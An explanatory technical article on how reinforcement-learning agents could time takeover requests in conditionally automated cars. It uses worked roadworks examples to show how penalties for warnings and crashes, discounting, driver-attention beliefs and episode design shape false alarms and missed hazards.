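# Learned takeover warnings in automated cars and the balance between false alarms and missed crashes

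## What a takeover request is and why its timing is hard

A conditionally automated car drives itself on certain roads and in certain conditions, and its driver may read or watch a film while it does. When the car nears the limit of what it can handle, it sends a takeover request, or warning for short, to signal that the driver must resume driving. Engineers can write the rule for sending warnings by hand, or they can use reinforcement learning, in which a program finds the rule by trial and error in a simulator. The program loses some points for every warning and many more for every crash, and what it learns depends heavily on the size of these two penalties.

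A car in automated mode is travelling along a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, while its driver reads a book. It passes a sign for roadworks 600 metres ahead. The works may block the car's lane, in which case the automation cannot get past by itself, or they may be on the hard shoulder and not affect the car. The car can ask the driver to take over now, wait for a better view, or make no request.

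### Who drives and who watches

ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines the usual scale of driving automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when the car makes a mistake. At Level 3 (conditional driving automation), the car does the whole driving task, including watching the road. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, a Level 3 driver does not have to monitor the road or the system but must always be available to resume driving.

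Being available demands less of a driver than watching does. An earlier edition of the scale, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), uses the example of a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having watched it. A Level 3 driver should notice a takeover request in the same way. The driver should also notice a failure that anybody would feel, such as a broken tie rod pulling the car to the left, even without a request.

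Much of the driving data available to researchers comes from Level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to watch the road. The levels are defined by the role the design expects of the driver, so a driver who neglects the road still has that role. When a Level 2 driver grabs the wheel at roadworks, he has usually seen the cones himself and disliked what the car was doing. His reaction is poor evidence of how a driver who was reading would respond to a chime, and a model trained on such records has the same limitation.

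The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the automation may operate, including road type, speed, weather and time of day. SAE International gives the example of a system for motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. A car with that last restriction reaches the limit of its domain at the roadworks.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, separates planned events from unplanned ones. A planned event, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway, is known when the driver switches the system on, so a fixed schedule is enough to time the takeover request. Unplanned events include road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. If learning can improve the timing of requests, it would be for these unplanned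 events.

After the request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds. If nobody takes over, the car may have a fallback called a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. The United Nations requires the lane-keeping systems it regulates to have one. The ISO/SAE scale is less demanding. Under it, a Level 3 system may be able to reach safety alone when there is an empty shoulder beside it but not when there is none, and a system that must always reach safety alone belongs at Level 4 or above. If the driver fails to respond for long enough, the vehicle may still brake to a controlled stop in its own path. Stopping in a live lane at the start of roadworks is better than driving into the cones, but other traffic then has to avoid the car. The fallback therefore reduces the danger of an unanswered or missing request but does not eliminate it.

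### The time a driver has and the time a driver needs

The moment of the request sets the time budget, which is the time left until the automation can no longer cope. This budget has to cover the takeover time, which is how long the driver needs to regain control. Takeover time starts at the request, but researchers differ on when it ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, finds one definition that ends at the start of manual driving and another that ends at the driver's first conscious input, and adopts the second.

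Neither definition covers whether the car will clear the obstacle. Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, therefore add the takeover time and the time to complete the manoeuvre to get the time budget. For a driver travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway who encounters a stationary car ahead for the first time, they allow 4 seconds to take over and assume another 2 to steer clear. They set these budgets by hand for people in a driving simulator, with no learning agent involved. The 4 seconds is also a rounded average, so a fair share of drivers will need longer. In the roadworks example, a car moving at 30 metres a second covers 180 metres in 6 seconds, so a request made closer than that leaves too little room for a driver who needs the full 6 seconds.

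One reason not to send the request at the sign, with 20 seconds left, is that people put off responding when they see no need to hurry. Tanshi and Söffker describe an earlier experiment that gave participants 8 seconds to take over when they approached a stationary car at 70 or 80 km/h or had to leave the motorway at an exit. The drivers delayed, and the researchers thought 8 seconds was too long for such simple situations. Extra time therefore doesn't automatically help, although the researchers' interpretation is based on only three scenarios and need not hold for a lane that is visibly closing.

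The bigger reason is that the request has to go out before it is clear whether the car needs the driver. Tanshi and Söffker assume that the automation can anticipate critical situations and send its request with time to spare. That is reasonable in a study of how much time people need, but anticipating those situations is the hard part of building the warning system.

### Four outcomes, and what waiting buys

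If the roadworks block the lane and the request comes in time, the warning is justified. If the car sends a request and the works turn out to be on the shoulder, that is a false alarm. If the works block the lane and the car sends no request, or sends it too late to use, that is a missed hazard. If the car can pass the works without the driver's help and sends no request, that is justified silence, and a good system should be in this state nearly all the time.

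A missed hazard does not always lead to a crash, since the driver may happen to look up or the car may brake hard enough by itself. False alarms are hard to identify because once the driver has taken over, nobody can see whether the automation would have handled the situation safely.

This example uses invented numbers to show the trade-off between early and accurate warnings. Suppose the car passes 100 such signs, and roadworks block its lane after 30 of them. At 600 metres, the car has only the sign as evidence, so it must warn every time or never. At 210 metres, its cameras recognise 27 of the 30 blocked lanes and mistake 7 of the 70 open lanes for blocked ones. At 120 metres, the cameras make no mistakes, but the driver has only 4 of the 6 seconds needed to take over.

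| Point of decision | Time left | Justified warnings | False alarms | Missed hazards | Justified silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m, warning at every sign | 20 s | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 210 m | 7 s | 27 | 7 | 3 | 63 |
| 120 m | 4 s | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

An earlier warning gives the driver more time but rests on weaker evidence. Better sensors would improve the results in the middle row of the table, and a driver who reacted faster would improve those in the bottom row, but the trade-off would remain as long as evidence arrives gradually. Deciding whether 210 metres is better than 600 requires someone to put a number on how bad 3 missed hazards are compared with 63 additional false alarms.

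### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a method for making a sequence of choices in which early choices affect what later ones can achieve. The program that makes the choices is called the agent. In this example, the agent chooses twice a second as the car approaches the roadworks.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the distance to the roadworks, the car's speed, whether the roadworks block the lane, what the driver is doing, and how long ago the agent sent a request, if it has sent one. An action is something the agent can do at one step, and here it can either send the request or wait. An agent that never sends a request is choosing to wait at every step.

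After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that may be negative. It loses the warning penalty, c, when it sends a request and the crash penalty, C, if the car crashes. In this simple version, the reward for every other step is zero. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. "Send the request at 210 metres if the cameras see cones across the lane" is a policy, and so is a neural network with a million weights. Training searches for the policy with the highest average total reward.

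The sum usually gives less weight to later rewards. With r₀ as the reward at the present step, r₁ at the next and so on, the agent maximises the expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. It looks like a technicality, and in a warning problem it is anything but. Stand at the last useful moment, 6 seconds or 12 steps before a crash. With γ at 0.99 the crash still counts for 0.99¹², or 89 per cent, of its penalty. With γ at 0.9 it counts for 28 per cent. The warning penalty falls due now, at full weight, so a designer who picks 0.9 has cut the crash penalty by more than two thirds without touching C.

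Together, these pieces make a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, the rewards and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The state should therefore include the time since the request. A driver who heard the chime three seconds ago is much closer to having control than one who has just heard it, but without the time, the state would be the same for both drivers.

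In such a process each action in each state has a value, the expected sum of discounted rewards if the agent takes that action and chooses as well as possible from then on. Writing s for the state, a for the action, s′ for the next state and a′ for the next action, the values obey the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, r is the reward for this step, and the maximum is taken over the actions available at the next step. The value of waiting at 600 metres is the reward for the next half second plus the discounted value of the better choice at 585 metres. The agent should send the request as soon as sending it has a higher value than waiting.

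At the sign, the agent does not know whether the works block the lane, although the model so far has assumed that it can see the true state. A partially observable Markov decision process adds this uncertainty to the model. The agent receives observations that depend on the true state but do not reveal it, and it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. In the invented numbers, its belief that the works block the lane starts at 0.30. If the cameras report a blocked lane at 210 metres, Bayes' rule raises the belief to 27/34, or 0.79. If they report an open lane, the belief falls to 3/66, or about 0.05. Waiting now has a value of its own because it gives the agent another observation, but it also leaves the driver less time to take over.

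The driver's state is also partly hidden from the car. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a synthesis of earlier research with no new experiment, describes a car that nears roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says he is ready. He may have understood the scene, or he may only be doing as the car asked. Looking at the road, understanding it, intending to intervene and being able to control the car are separate and develop at different speeds, so the car can use a camera to observe where the driver is looking but has to infer whether he is ready.

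### Predicting is not deciding

Few published studies train an agent to send takeover requests. Related work can still be useful, but it is often about something other than whether to warn the driver.

A model trained on Level 2 records may predict when drivers will take over rather than when they need to. At roadworks, it may give a high probability because attentive drivers like to have their hands on the wheel near cones, even where the car would have passed safely. If the model also receives a signal that the driver is absorbed in a book, the probability should fall, because people who are reading seldom intervene unprompted, even though they most need the request. A system that issued requests whenever this probability was high would warn drivers who were about to act anyway.

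A model may instead predict a crash. This is closer to what the agent needs, but a crash probability doesn't account for whether the driver can do anything to prevent it. If the model correctly predicts a crash one second ahead, the car has reason to brake automatically rather than alert a driver who is reading, who would probably have too little time to respond. Also, when a driver steered away in time, the data show no crash, so a model trained without accounting for the driver's action can learn that the situation was safe.

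The word "takeover" can be confusing because it can also mean an intervention that the car did not request. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a driving agent, and a human mentor intervenes during training when the agent drives badly. A penalty called the "takeover cost" is applied at the first step of each intervention and depends on how far the agent's action differed from the human's. The agent learns to drive without needing the mentor to intervene. It never decides whether to alert anyone, so the takeover cost is not a penalty for issuing warnings.

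Deciding whether to warn requires comparing what would happen with and without the request, and weighing how bad each outcome would be. Both kinds of prediction can inform the comparison, but neither determines how much weight each outcome should get. A model trained only on cases with a request, or only on cases without one, cannot predict what difference the request would make. Feng asks for data that record which rule made each decision, including decisions not to warn. Without these records, a warning system may look effective only because it issued warnings in easy situations or to drivers who would have responded well anyway.

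## Deciding what the agent observes and what it may do

Before training an agent to send takeover requests, a designer has to define the task as a decision process. The designer specifies what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how often it chooses one, and what ends an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). These choices limit what training can achieve. For example, without a camera on the driver, the agent cannot learn to give earlier warnings to drivers who are reading than to drivers who are watching the road.

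### What belongs in the state

The state at the roadworks needs to include the vehicles in neighbouring lanes and some measure of how well the automation is likely to cope, as well as the distance, the car's speed and whether the works block the lane. Two cars at the same spot are in different situations if low sun is dazzling one car's cameras.

Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021) compute a measure of this kind in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, using decision analysis with thresholds rather than an agent that learns by trial and error. They track the conditions that define the operational design domain, from road type and weather to tyre pressure, forecast them several steps ahead, and calculate the probability that the car will have left its domain by then. They want the forecast to cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a buffer. Their example forecast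 covers ten half-second steps, or five seconds, which is one second less than the driver in the roadworks example may need.

The state must also include the driver's attention and the time since the last warning. Without either one, the agent cannot tell some different situations apart. In the table below, a driver who is reading needs 6 seconds, as before, and a driver who is watching the road needs 3.5 seconds (an invented figure).

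| Left out of the state | What the agent observes | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's attention | 210 m to go, cameras report a blocked lane | The driver is watching the road, so the car can wait for a better view | The driver is reading, so the request should go out now |
| Time since the last warning | 120 m to go, lane blocked, driver's hands off the wheel | The car sent a request 3 seconds ago and the driver is about to take over | The car has sent no request, and it is too late for a reader, so the car should brake |

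The agent has to respond the same way to both possibilities in each row, so it will be wrong in one of them. Training will settle on whichever response has the lower average penalty, which depends on how often each situation came up in the simulator. A neural network with a memory of its own actions can determine when it last sent a warning, but not where the driver is looking unless a sensor provides evidence.

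A designer could keep adding interaction history, such as the driver's earlier answers and declined offers of help. Feng sensibly suggests adding it when it explains differences in drivers' responses that the existing observations miss. The designer could also add the driver's trust in the car. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) compares two models of when people decide to take over, and the one that includes trust predicts better. Those decisions depend on whether the person believes the car can handle an incident, so the result may not apply to how quickly someone answers a request.

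### A belief about the driver's attention

Since a camera shows only where the driver is looking, Ríos Insua and colleagues treat the driver's true state as an unknown that the car has to infer from evidence such as head position and blinking. To update its belief at every step, the car forecasts how the driver's state may have changed and then weighs each possible state by how well it explains the new sensor reading. With h for the driver's old state and h′ for the new one, the update is

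new belief in h′ ∝ P(reading | h′) × Σ P(h′ | h) × old belief in h

where the sum runs over all the old states, and the car rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the car starts with a belief of 0.30 that its driver is following the road and 0.70 that he is absorbed in a book. The camera reports "eyes on road" 90 per cent of the time for a driver who is following the road, and 20 per cent of the time for a reader, because readers glance up. If the driver's state doesn't change, one such report raises the belief that he is following the road to 0.27/0.41, or 0.66, and a second raises it to 0.90.

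An agent that kept only the most likely state would act after the first report as if the driver were certainly watching. It could then wait until 120 metres, where 4 seconds remain, and in 34 per cent of such cases the driver would be reading and have too little time. An agent that keeps the whole belief can account for that 34 per cent by sending the request sooner or, if there is time, taking half a second to look again.

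Evidence is weaker when the car has caused it, as with Feng's driver, who may glance up only because the car asked. In the invented numbers, suppose the car has just sounded a chime and 80 per cent of drivers who are reading look up. The same "eyes on road" report then raises the belief from 0.30 to only 0.33. The camera is as accurate as before, but nearly everyone looks up at a chime. The probability of each sensor reading should therefore depend on the agent's last action as well as on the driver's state.

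### Handing over before a deadline

*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) defines a semi-autonomous system as one that a human and a machine both control, but not at the same time. The model's state records where the car is and who is in control. Each action combines a driving choice (which road to take at a junction) with a choice of who should drive next. The transfer to a new driver can fail, so a separate function gives the probability that it succeeds.

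That probability comes from a smaller decision process, which Wray (2019) sets out in full in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*. The process is partially observable and runs for a limited number of steps, which could be seconds. Its state contains the time left, the driver's condition, the last message and how long ago the car sent it. At each step the agent sends a message, stays silent or aborts. If it doesn't abort, control passes to the driver with a probability that depends on the driver's condition, the message and the message's age. Otherwise the driver's condition may change and the time left falls by one step. The process ends in success, failure or an aborted transfer.

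Only the driver's condition is hidden from the agent, which initially treats every possible condition as equally likely. It must therefore choose messages without knowing how much prompting the driver needs. A continuous alarm works well but annoys people more than a blinking light, which is less effective. Wray and colleagues envisage messages that become increasingly persistent.

The model is hierarchical because a route plan covers minutes or hours, while a handover takes seconds. Modelling every second of every possible handover along the route would multiply the number of states by 387, to about 76,000, in Pittsburgh, the smallest of the ten cities in Wray's tests. Wray instead solves the handover problem in advance for a few kinds of situation, such as straight roads and turns, and gives the route planner only the chances of success. The planner can then account for the risk of a failed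 handover when it chooses roads.

Wray also proves a safety property. His car model has an optimal policy that is "strong", meaning it never leaves the "live" states, in which whoever is in control is able to drive. The proof assumes the car can always abort safely by pulling over, which it can't do where roadworks have closed the shoulder. The 2016 definition also treats the human as able to drive on every road, so a state still counts as live when a half-asleep driver takes the wheel.

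The larger gap for a takeover-request agent is that Wray's model includes no uncertainty about the road. The car needs the driver because the map shows a road it cannot drive, so the model has no false alarms. Under the UN regulation, these are planned events. The model is also a planner, so someone has to supply its probabilities. Extending it to the roadworks would require another hidden variable for whether the works block the lane. The designer would also have to account for glances prompted by the car, because the model's sensor readings depend only on the driver's condition. One remedy would be to add "looked up because the car asked" as a separate driver condition.

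### Choosing the driver for a whole trip

van Wyk, Khojandi and Masoud (2020), in *Optimal switching policy between driving entities in semi-autonomous vehicles*, ask who should drive at each point of a trip so that its expected safety cost is as low as possible. Bright light, heavy rain and poor road signs can make the automation worse than a person. But changing drivers has a short-term risk of its own, mainly because a person who has not been driving has lost track of the situation. Their Markov decision process weighs the two against each other as conditions change along the way.

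Planning over the whole trip lets the agent compare the risk a handover adds with the risk it avoids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heavy rain makes the automation riskier than the driver by 3 units a minute, and that a handover to the driver and back adds 9 units. In a two-minute shower, switching would avoid 6 units of risk but add 9, so the automation should keep driving. If the rain lasts five minutes, switching would avoid 15 units, so the driver should take over. A rule that compared only the current risks of the automation and the driver would switch in both cases.

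In a second version of the model, the risk from the road and its surroundings is only partially observable. Van Wyk and colleagues also calculate what happens when the car or the driver misjudges that risk. In Wray's model, the uncertainty is about the driver instead. An agent approaching roadworks faces both kinds of uncertainty, and they interact, because whether the lane is blocked matters much less if the driver is already watching. The agent in van Wyk's model also chooses who drives rather than sending a message, so the model would need something like Wray's handover process before it could be used to time a request.

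### Learning when to switch

A planner needs to know in advance how well each party drives. Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, have their algorithm learn this from experience. Their process has two layers. In the switching layer, the algorithm chooses who is in control, and that driver then steers left, right or straight on. In the action layer, the road responds. Over an episode of L steps, the algorithm tries to minimise the expected value of

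Σ [cₑ(sₜ, aₜ) + c_c(dₜ) + cₓ(dₜ, dₜ₋₁)]

where s is the state, a the steering action and d the driver in control. The term cₑ is the cost of what happens on the road, c_c is the cost of having that driver in control, and cₓ is the cost of changing drivers. The last is the closest thing here to a warning penalty, although a designer can also charge it when control goes back to the machine.

With two layers, the algorithm can learn separately how each driver behaves and how the road responds. Steering left into a stone has the same effect whoever is driving, so the algorithm can learn how the road responds from every driver's experience. It records how often each outcome occurs and calculates a range of plausible probabilities around that frequency. It then plans as if the most favourable probabilities in those ranges were true. If a driver has little record in heavy traffic, the range is wide,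 so the algorithm rates the driver favourably. The range narrows as the driver gains experience there, and the algorithm stops choosing them if they drive badly in those conditions.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total extra cost compared with using the best switching policy from the start. Write |S| for the number of states, |A| for the number of steering actions and T for the total number of steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with fewer drivers than states, the regret is with high probability at most of the order of

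L |S| √(|A| T)

When the number of steps quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the limit on average regret per step halves and the average eventually approaches zero. It would not approach zero in a system that always let the human drive or always let the machine drive. In the simulations, the regret of both grew in proportion to the number of steps.

For a single pair of drivers, the guarantee is no better than that of UCRL2, a standard algorithm that ignores the two-layer structure. UCRL2's limit depends on the number of drivers where the new algorithm's depends on the number of steering actions, so with two drivers and three actions, UCRL2's is slightly lower. The new algorithm's advantage comes when many cars share what they learn about the road. For 100 cars, UCRL2's limit is 100 times as high, but the part of the new algorithm's limit that comes from learning the road rises only tenfold.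 Balazadeh and colleagues envision a manufacturer that collects data from millions of drivers and fits a switching policy to each.

The experiments used a simulated three-lane road with episodes of ten steps. The penalty was 2 for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car. The machine driver had trained on empty roads. No real people took part; the human driver was a program that chose the road cell with the lowest penalty according to noisy estimates. The algorithm learned to give control to the machine in light traffic and to the human in heavy traffic. When human control and switching carried no penalty, it gave the human control more often. With ten different simulated humans and shared knowledge of the road, the algorithm's regret was well below that of UCRL2.

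The mathematics assumes a finite number of states that the algorithm can observe, episodes of fixed length, and drivers whose behaviour depends only on the current state. The last assumption can be relaxed to let behaviour also depend on who was in control one step earlier. Even so, a newly chosen driver acts in the same step, and the paper does not cover differences in reaction time, although the delay before the driver responds is most of the problem in a Level 3 car. A designer could add a clock to the state to show the time since the takeover request, but a clock with ten settings multiplies the number of states by ten. This also raises the limit on regret tenfold, so reaching the same average guarantee takes 100 times as many steps.

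A more basic problem with using this on a road is that the guarantee covers the total penalty accumulated during learning, including penalties for mistakes, and does not rule out a crash in any particular episode. The algorithm also deliberately tries the drivers it has the least data on, so it should be run in a simulator.

### One warning or several stages

If the agent can only wait or send a takeover request, that request has to both get the driver's attention and hand over the driving. A pre-alert, such as a soft chime with the message "roadworks ahead", separates the two by prompting the driver to look up while the car keeps driving.

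In the earlier example, roadworks block the lane after 30 of the 100 signs. The car now gives a pre-alert at every sign, 600 metres out. If every driver looks up and keeps watching, each needs only 3.5 seconds to take over, so the car can wait until 120 metres to send a request, when the cameras make no mistakes and 4 seconds remain. It sends 30 requests, all justified and in time. Without pre-alerts, the best it could do at 210 metres was 7 false alarms and 3 missed hazards.

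The drawback is 70 pre-alerts for roadworks that didn't affect the car. If one driver in five goes back to his book, 6 of the 30 requests also come too late, which is worse than the simple system. The pre-alert is therefore most useful when the agent keeps checking whether the driver is watching and, if he has stopped, sends the request at 210 metres.

Ríos Insua and colleagues use stages of this kind with fixed thresholds. Their car gives a standard warning when the probability of leaving its domain passes one level and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. If the driver doesn't respond to warnings about their state and conditions become too dangerous, the car goes into an emergency mode and stops. A learning agent could have the same actions and learn the thresholds.

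The list of actions can be much longer. *MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for Level 2 cars that can suggest a warning, an explanation, a different following distance or a change to the cabin's temperature. It doesn't steer or brake, and its job is broader than takeover requests. When the driver of a Level 3 car has only seconds to take over, the actions have to be quick. Feng notes that a follow-up question takes attention and time, and that evidence for a fixed message doesn't automatically apply to a dialogue built around it.

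Adding actions also increases what has to be learned. In Wray's handover model, the number of states is roughly the number of time steps left, times the possible ages of the last message, times the driver's conditions, times the messages. With 20 seconds in half-second steps, three driver conditions and a choice between silence and a request, that comes to 40 × 40 × 3 × 2, or 9,600. Adding a pre-alert brings it to 14,400. A computer can easily handle that many states, but each new message also needs its own estimates of how drivers respond to it, which have to come from experiments with people.

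An emergency stop can be one of the agent's actions or a separate rule that takes effect when time runs out. A separate rule is easier to test, and a badly trained agent cannot switch it off. The agent should still train with the rule running, because otherwise it will learn to time its requests for a car without a fallback. In either design, the simulator should simulate some failed stops. In Wray's model, aborting always works, and an agent trained on that assumption gains too little from asking for help early.

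### How often to decide and when to end an episode

The car in the example travels 15 metres between decisions if the agent decides every half second. Shorter intervals suit finer control. The agent in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) decides ten times a second, in a simulator that updates fifty times a second, but it models the driver after the takeover and has to steer. A warning agent gains little from deciding that often if the driver takes 4 seconds to respond.

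Halving the interval also quadruples the number of states in Wray's model, because each state contains two clocks. A shorter interval requires a higher discount factor too. If the agent makes ten decisions a second and the factor stays at 0.99, a crash 6 seconds away is 60 steps off instead of 12 and counts for 55 per cent of its penalty instead of 89. Keeping it at 89 per cent takes a factor of about 0.998. An agent that decides ten times a second may also start and cancel a request before the driver has looked up, so it is reasonable to prevent it from cancelling a request once sent.

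When the episode ends affects what the agent learns. If it ends as soon as the driver takes the wheel, the agent receives the warning penalty but no penalty for a later crash, so it can learn to hand difficult situations to drivers who aren't ready. Wray's handover model ends at this point and counts the transfer as a success, although Feng calls the driver's first touch of the controls an incomplete measure of readiness. Ending too early can also discourage warnings. If the simulator stops 50 metres before the roadworks, an agent that never warns the driver is never penalised for a crash there.

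A safer choice is to run each episode until the car has passed the roadworks or stopped, and to penalize the agent for a crash no matter who was driving. The simulator must then model a driver who can take the wheel in time and still drive badly for the next few seconds.

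## Setting the penalties for warnings and crashes

Penalizing the agent for every crash, whoever is driving, still requires choosing how large the penalty should be. The ratio of the crash penalty, C, to the warning penalty, c, determines how likely a hazard must be before the agent sends a request, and whether the agent warns early or waits for a better view.

### The probability at which a warning pays

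Suppose the agent has one chance to warn the driver. Let p be the probability of a hazard, h₀ the probability that a hazard ends in a crash without a warning, and h₁ the probability that it ends in a crash with a warning. A needless takeover can also cause a crash, since a driver who looks up from a book and grabs the wheel may swerve. Let r be the probability that it does (in this section, r no longer stands for a reward).

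Silence costs ph₀C on average. A warning costs c for certain, plus ph₁C for hazards that the driver fails to avoid and (1 − p)rC for needless takeovers that go wrong. The warning is cheaper when

p(h₀ − h₁)C > c + (1 − p)rC

and solving for p gives the warning threshold:

p* = (c + rC) / ((h₀ − h₁ + r)C)

With invented values of C = 1,000, c = 1, h₀ = 0.9, h₁ = 0.2 and r = 0, the threshold is only 1/700. In situations at the threshold, the agent would give 699 false alarms for every justified warning. At the roadworks, even after the cameras report an open lane, the agent's belief that the works block the lane is about 0.05, or 32 times the threshold, so it would warn at every sign. The agent would warn after a report of a blocked lane and stay silent after a report of an open one only if c were between about 32 and 556.

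If the warning penalty c is above 700, the threshold exceeds 1 and the agent never warns, even when a hazard is certain. In this example, a warning lowers the chance of a crash by at most 0.7, so it can reduce the expected crash penalty by at most 700.

Raising r from 0 to 0.001 doubles the threshold to about 1/350, just as doubling c would. With r at 0.001, the threshold would be 1/701 even if c were zero. If the simulator includes the dangers of needless takeovers, the agent is already penalized for them, and a designer who also raises c to cover them penalizes the same harm twice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes this kind of double counting in its eight checks for a badly designed reward.

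The threshold also depends on the driver. Someone who is watching the road may react without a request, which lowers h₀ and makes the warning less useful. With h₀ at 0.3 and h₁ at 0.1, the threshold rises from 1/700 to 1/200. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a mathematical rule for passing control between a human and a machine, in which the switching point likewise depends on how readily the human overrides the machine, and on the costs of control and of switching.

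Time has a similar effect. As the last useful moment passes, h₁ rises towards h₀, and once the gap between them is smaller than c/C, the agent should stay silent. The same thing happens in aviation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its reward includes a large penalty for a collision and a smaller one for each advisory. A computer works out the best policy backwards from the moment of collision, without trial and error. In a simplified example, the best policy gives no advisory in the final moments, when neither climbing nor descending can prevent the collision. A car in that position should brake by itself. A late alert might still help the driver brace, but the agent will only learn to give one if the reward includes that benefit.

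The ACAS X example also has a much earlier period of silence. When two aircraft fly level at nearly the same height, the best policy is to wait until it is clear whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. The formula for p* cannot produce this behaviour because it leaves out the option of waiting.

### When waiting brings information

Now suppose the agent can warn early or late. The hazard is real with probability 0.05, and a real hazard always causes a crash if the driver gets no warning. An early warning prevents 95 per cent of these crashes. A late warning prevents only 60 per cent, but by then the agent can detect whether the hazard is real. C is 1,000, and needless takeovers are harmless.

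The expected penalty for warning early is c + 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000, or c + 2.5. If the agent waits, it warns only in the 5 per cent of cases with a real hazard, and 40 per cent of those still end in a crash. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.05 × (c + 400), or 0.05c + 20. The two are equal when c is about 18.4.

A late warning is worth sending only if c + 400 is less than 1,000, the cost of a crash that is certain to happen. So when c is above 600, an agent that waits never warns, and waiting costs 0.05 × 1,000, or 50. The table shows the three ranges, with the action values (the costs with a minus sign) for one value of c in each.

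| Warning penalty | What the agent does | Value of warning early | Value of waiting | False alarms per 1,000 approaches | Crashes per 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 18.4 (here 10) | Warns early every time | −12.5 | −20.5 | 950 | 2.5 |
| 18.4 to 600 (here 100) | Waits, then warns if the hazard is real | −102.5 | −25 | 0 | 20 |
| Above 600 (here 700) | Never warns | −702.5 | −50 | 0 | 50 |

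Raising c from 18 to 19 makes crashes eight times as frequent, but raising it further, to 599, changes nothing. With more decision points and more varied situations the steps would be smaller, but there is no reason to expect the behaviour to change smoothly with c. A designer who tries three values of c and sees the same behaviour each time cannot conclude that c doesn't matter.

In this case, the one-step formula recommends warning early for any c up to 47.5, because it compares an early warning with no warning at all. That is wrong for c between 18.4 and 47.5, where the agent does better by waiting.

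The agent never warns when c is above 600 because it is penalized for justified warnings as well as false alarms. A simulator can check whether the car would have handled the situation without the driver, so a designer could apply the penalty c to false alarms only. In the two-step example, the agent would still switch from warning early to waiting when c reached 18.4, but it would never stop warning altogether, however large c became. This is less practical on real roads, where false alarms are hard to identify.

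### How discounting shrinks the crash penalty

These calculations ignore discounting, so they count a crash at its full penalty. With ten decisions a second, a crash six seconds away keeps 55 per cent of its penalty at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.2 per cent at 0.9.

In the one-step example with r = 0, a factor of 0.99 raises the threshold from 1/700 to about 1/380. A factor of 0.9 raises it to 0.79, so the agent would stay silent unless a hazard was very likely. From c and C alone, one would expect the agent to warn all the time.

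CIRL, an agent that learned to drive from camera images, used similar settings, with steps of 100 milliseconds and a discount factor of 0.9, according to Knox and colleagues. It steered the car and sent no warnings, but a warning agent with the same settings would give almost no weight to the penalty for a crash six seconds ahead.

Raising the discount factor is a better remedy than raising C. Multiplying C by 556 would restore the full weight of a crash six seconds away, but a crash two seconds away would then count for 68 times its full weight. Knox and colleagues note the usual view that a task with a definite end, such as a single drive, should have no discounting in the problem itself, and that discounting is an aid to learning. A designer can therefore train with a factor just below 1 and compare the finished policies by their undiscounted totals.

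### What badly set penalties look like

An agent that warns constantly usually has too low a warning penalty, but the simulator can also cause this. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to advise aircraft. They generated training encounters so that about 40 per cent would end in a near collision if the aircraft did nothing. Frequent danger gives an agent more to learn from. But if 40 per cent of simulated approaches contained a hazard and only 5 per cent of real ones did, a warning agent would overestimate the odds of a hazard almost thirteenfold, with much the same effect as making C 13 times too large.

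A high crash penalty can also leave an agent stuck with a poor policy early in training. Knox and colleagues discuss the concern that a driving agent with a large collision penalty will learn to stay parked because it still drives badly. A warning agent might similarly learn to request takeovers constantly, because this avoids the worst losses, and then rarely try staying silent again. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

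An agent can stay silent because of a warning penalty that nobody meant to include. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes giving a driving agent a small reward for every time step without a collision. Suppose a warning agent receives 0.01 per step, ten times a second, for as long as the car drives itself. If the driver takes over ten minutes before the end of the trip, the agent loses 60 in rewards. With c set to 1, the total penalty for the warning is 61, which is enough to make the agent in the two-step example wait when it should warn early.

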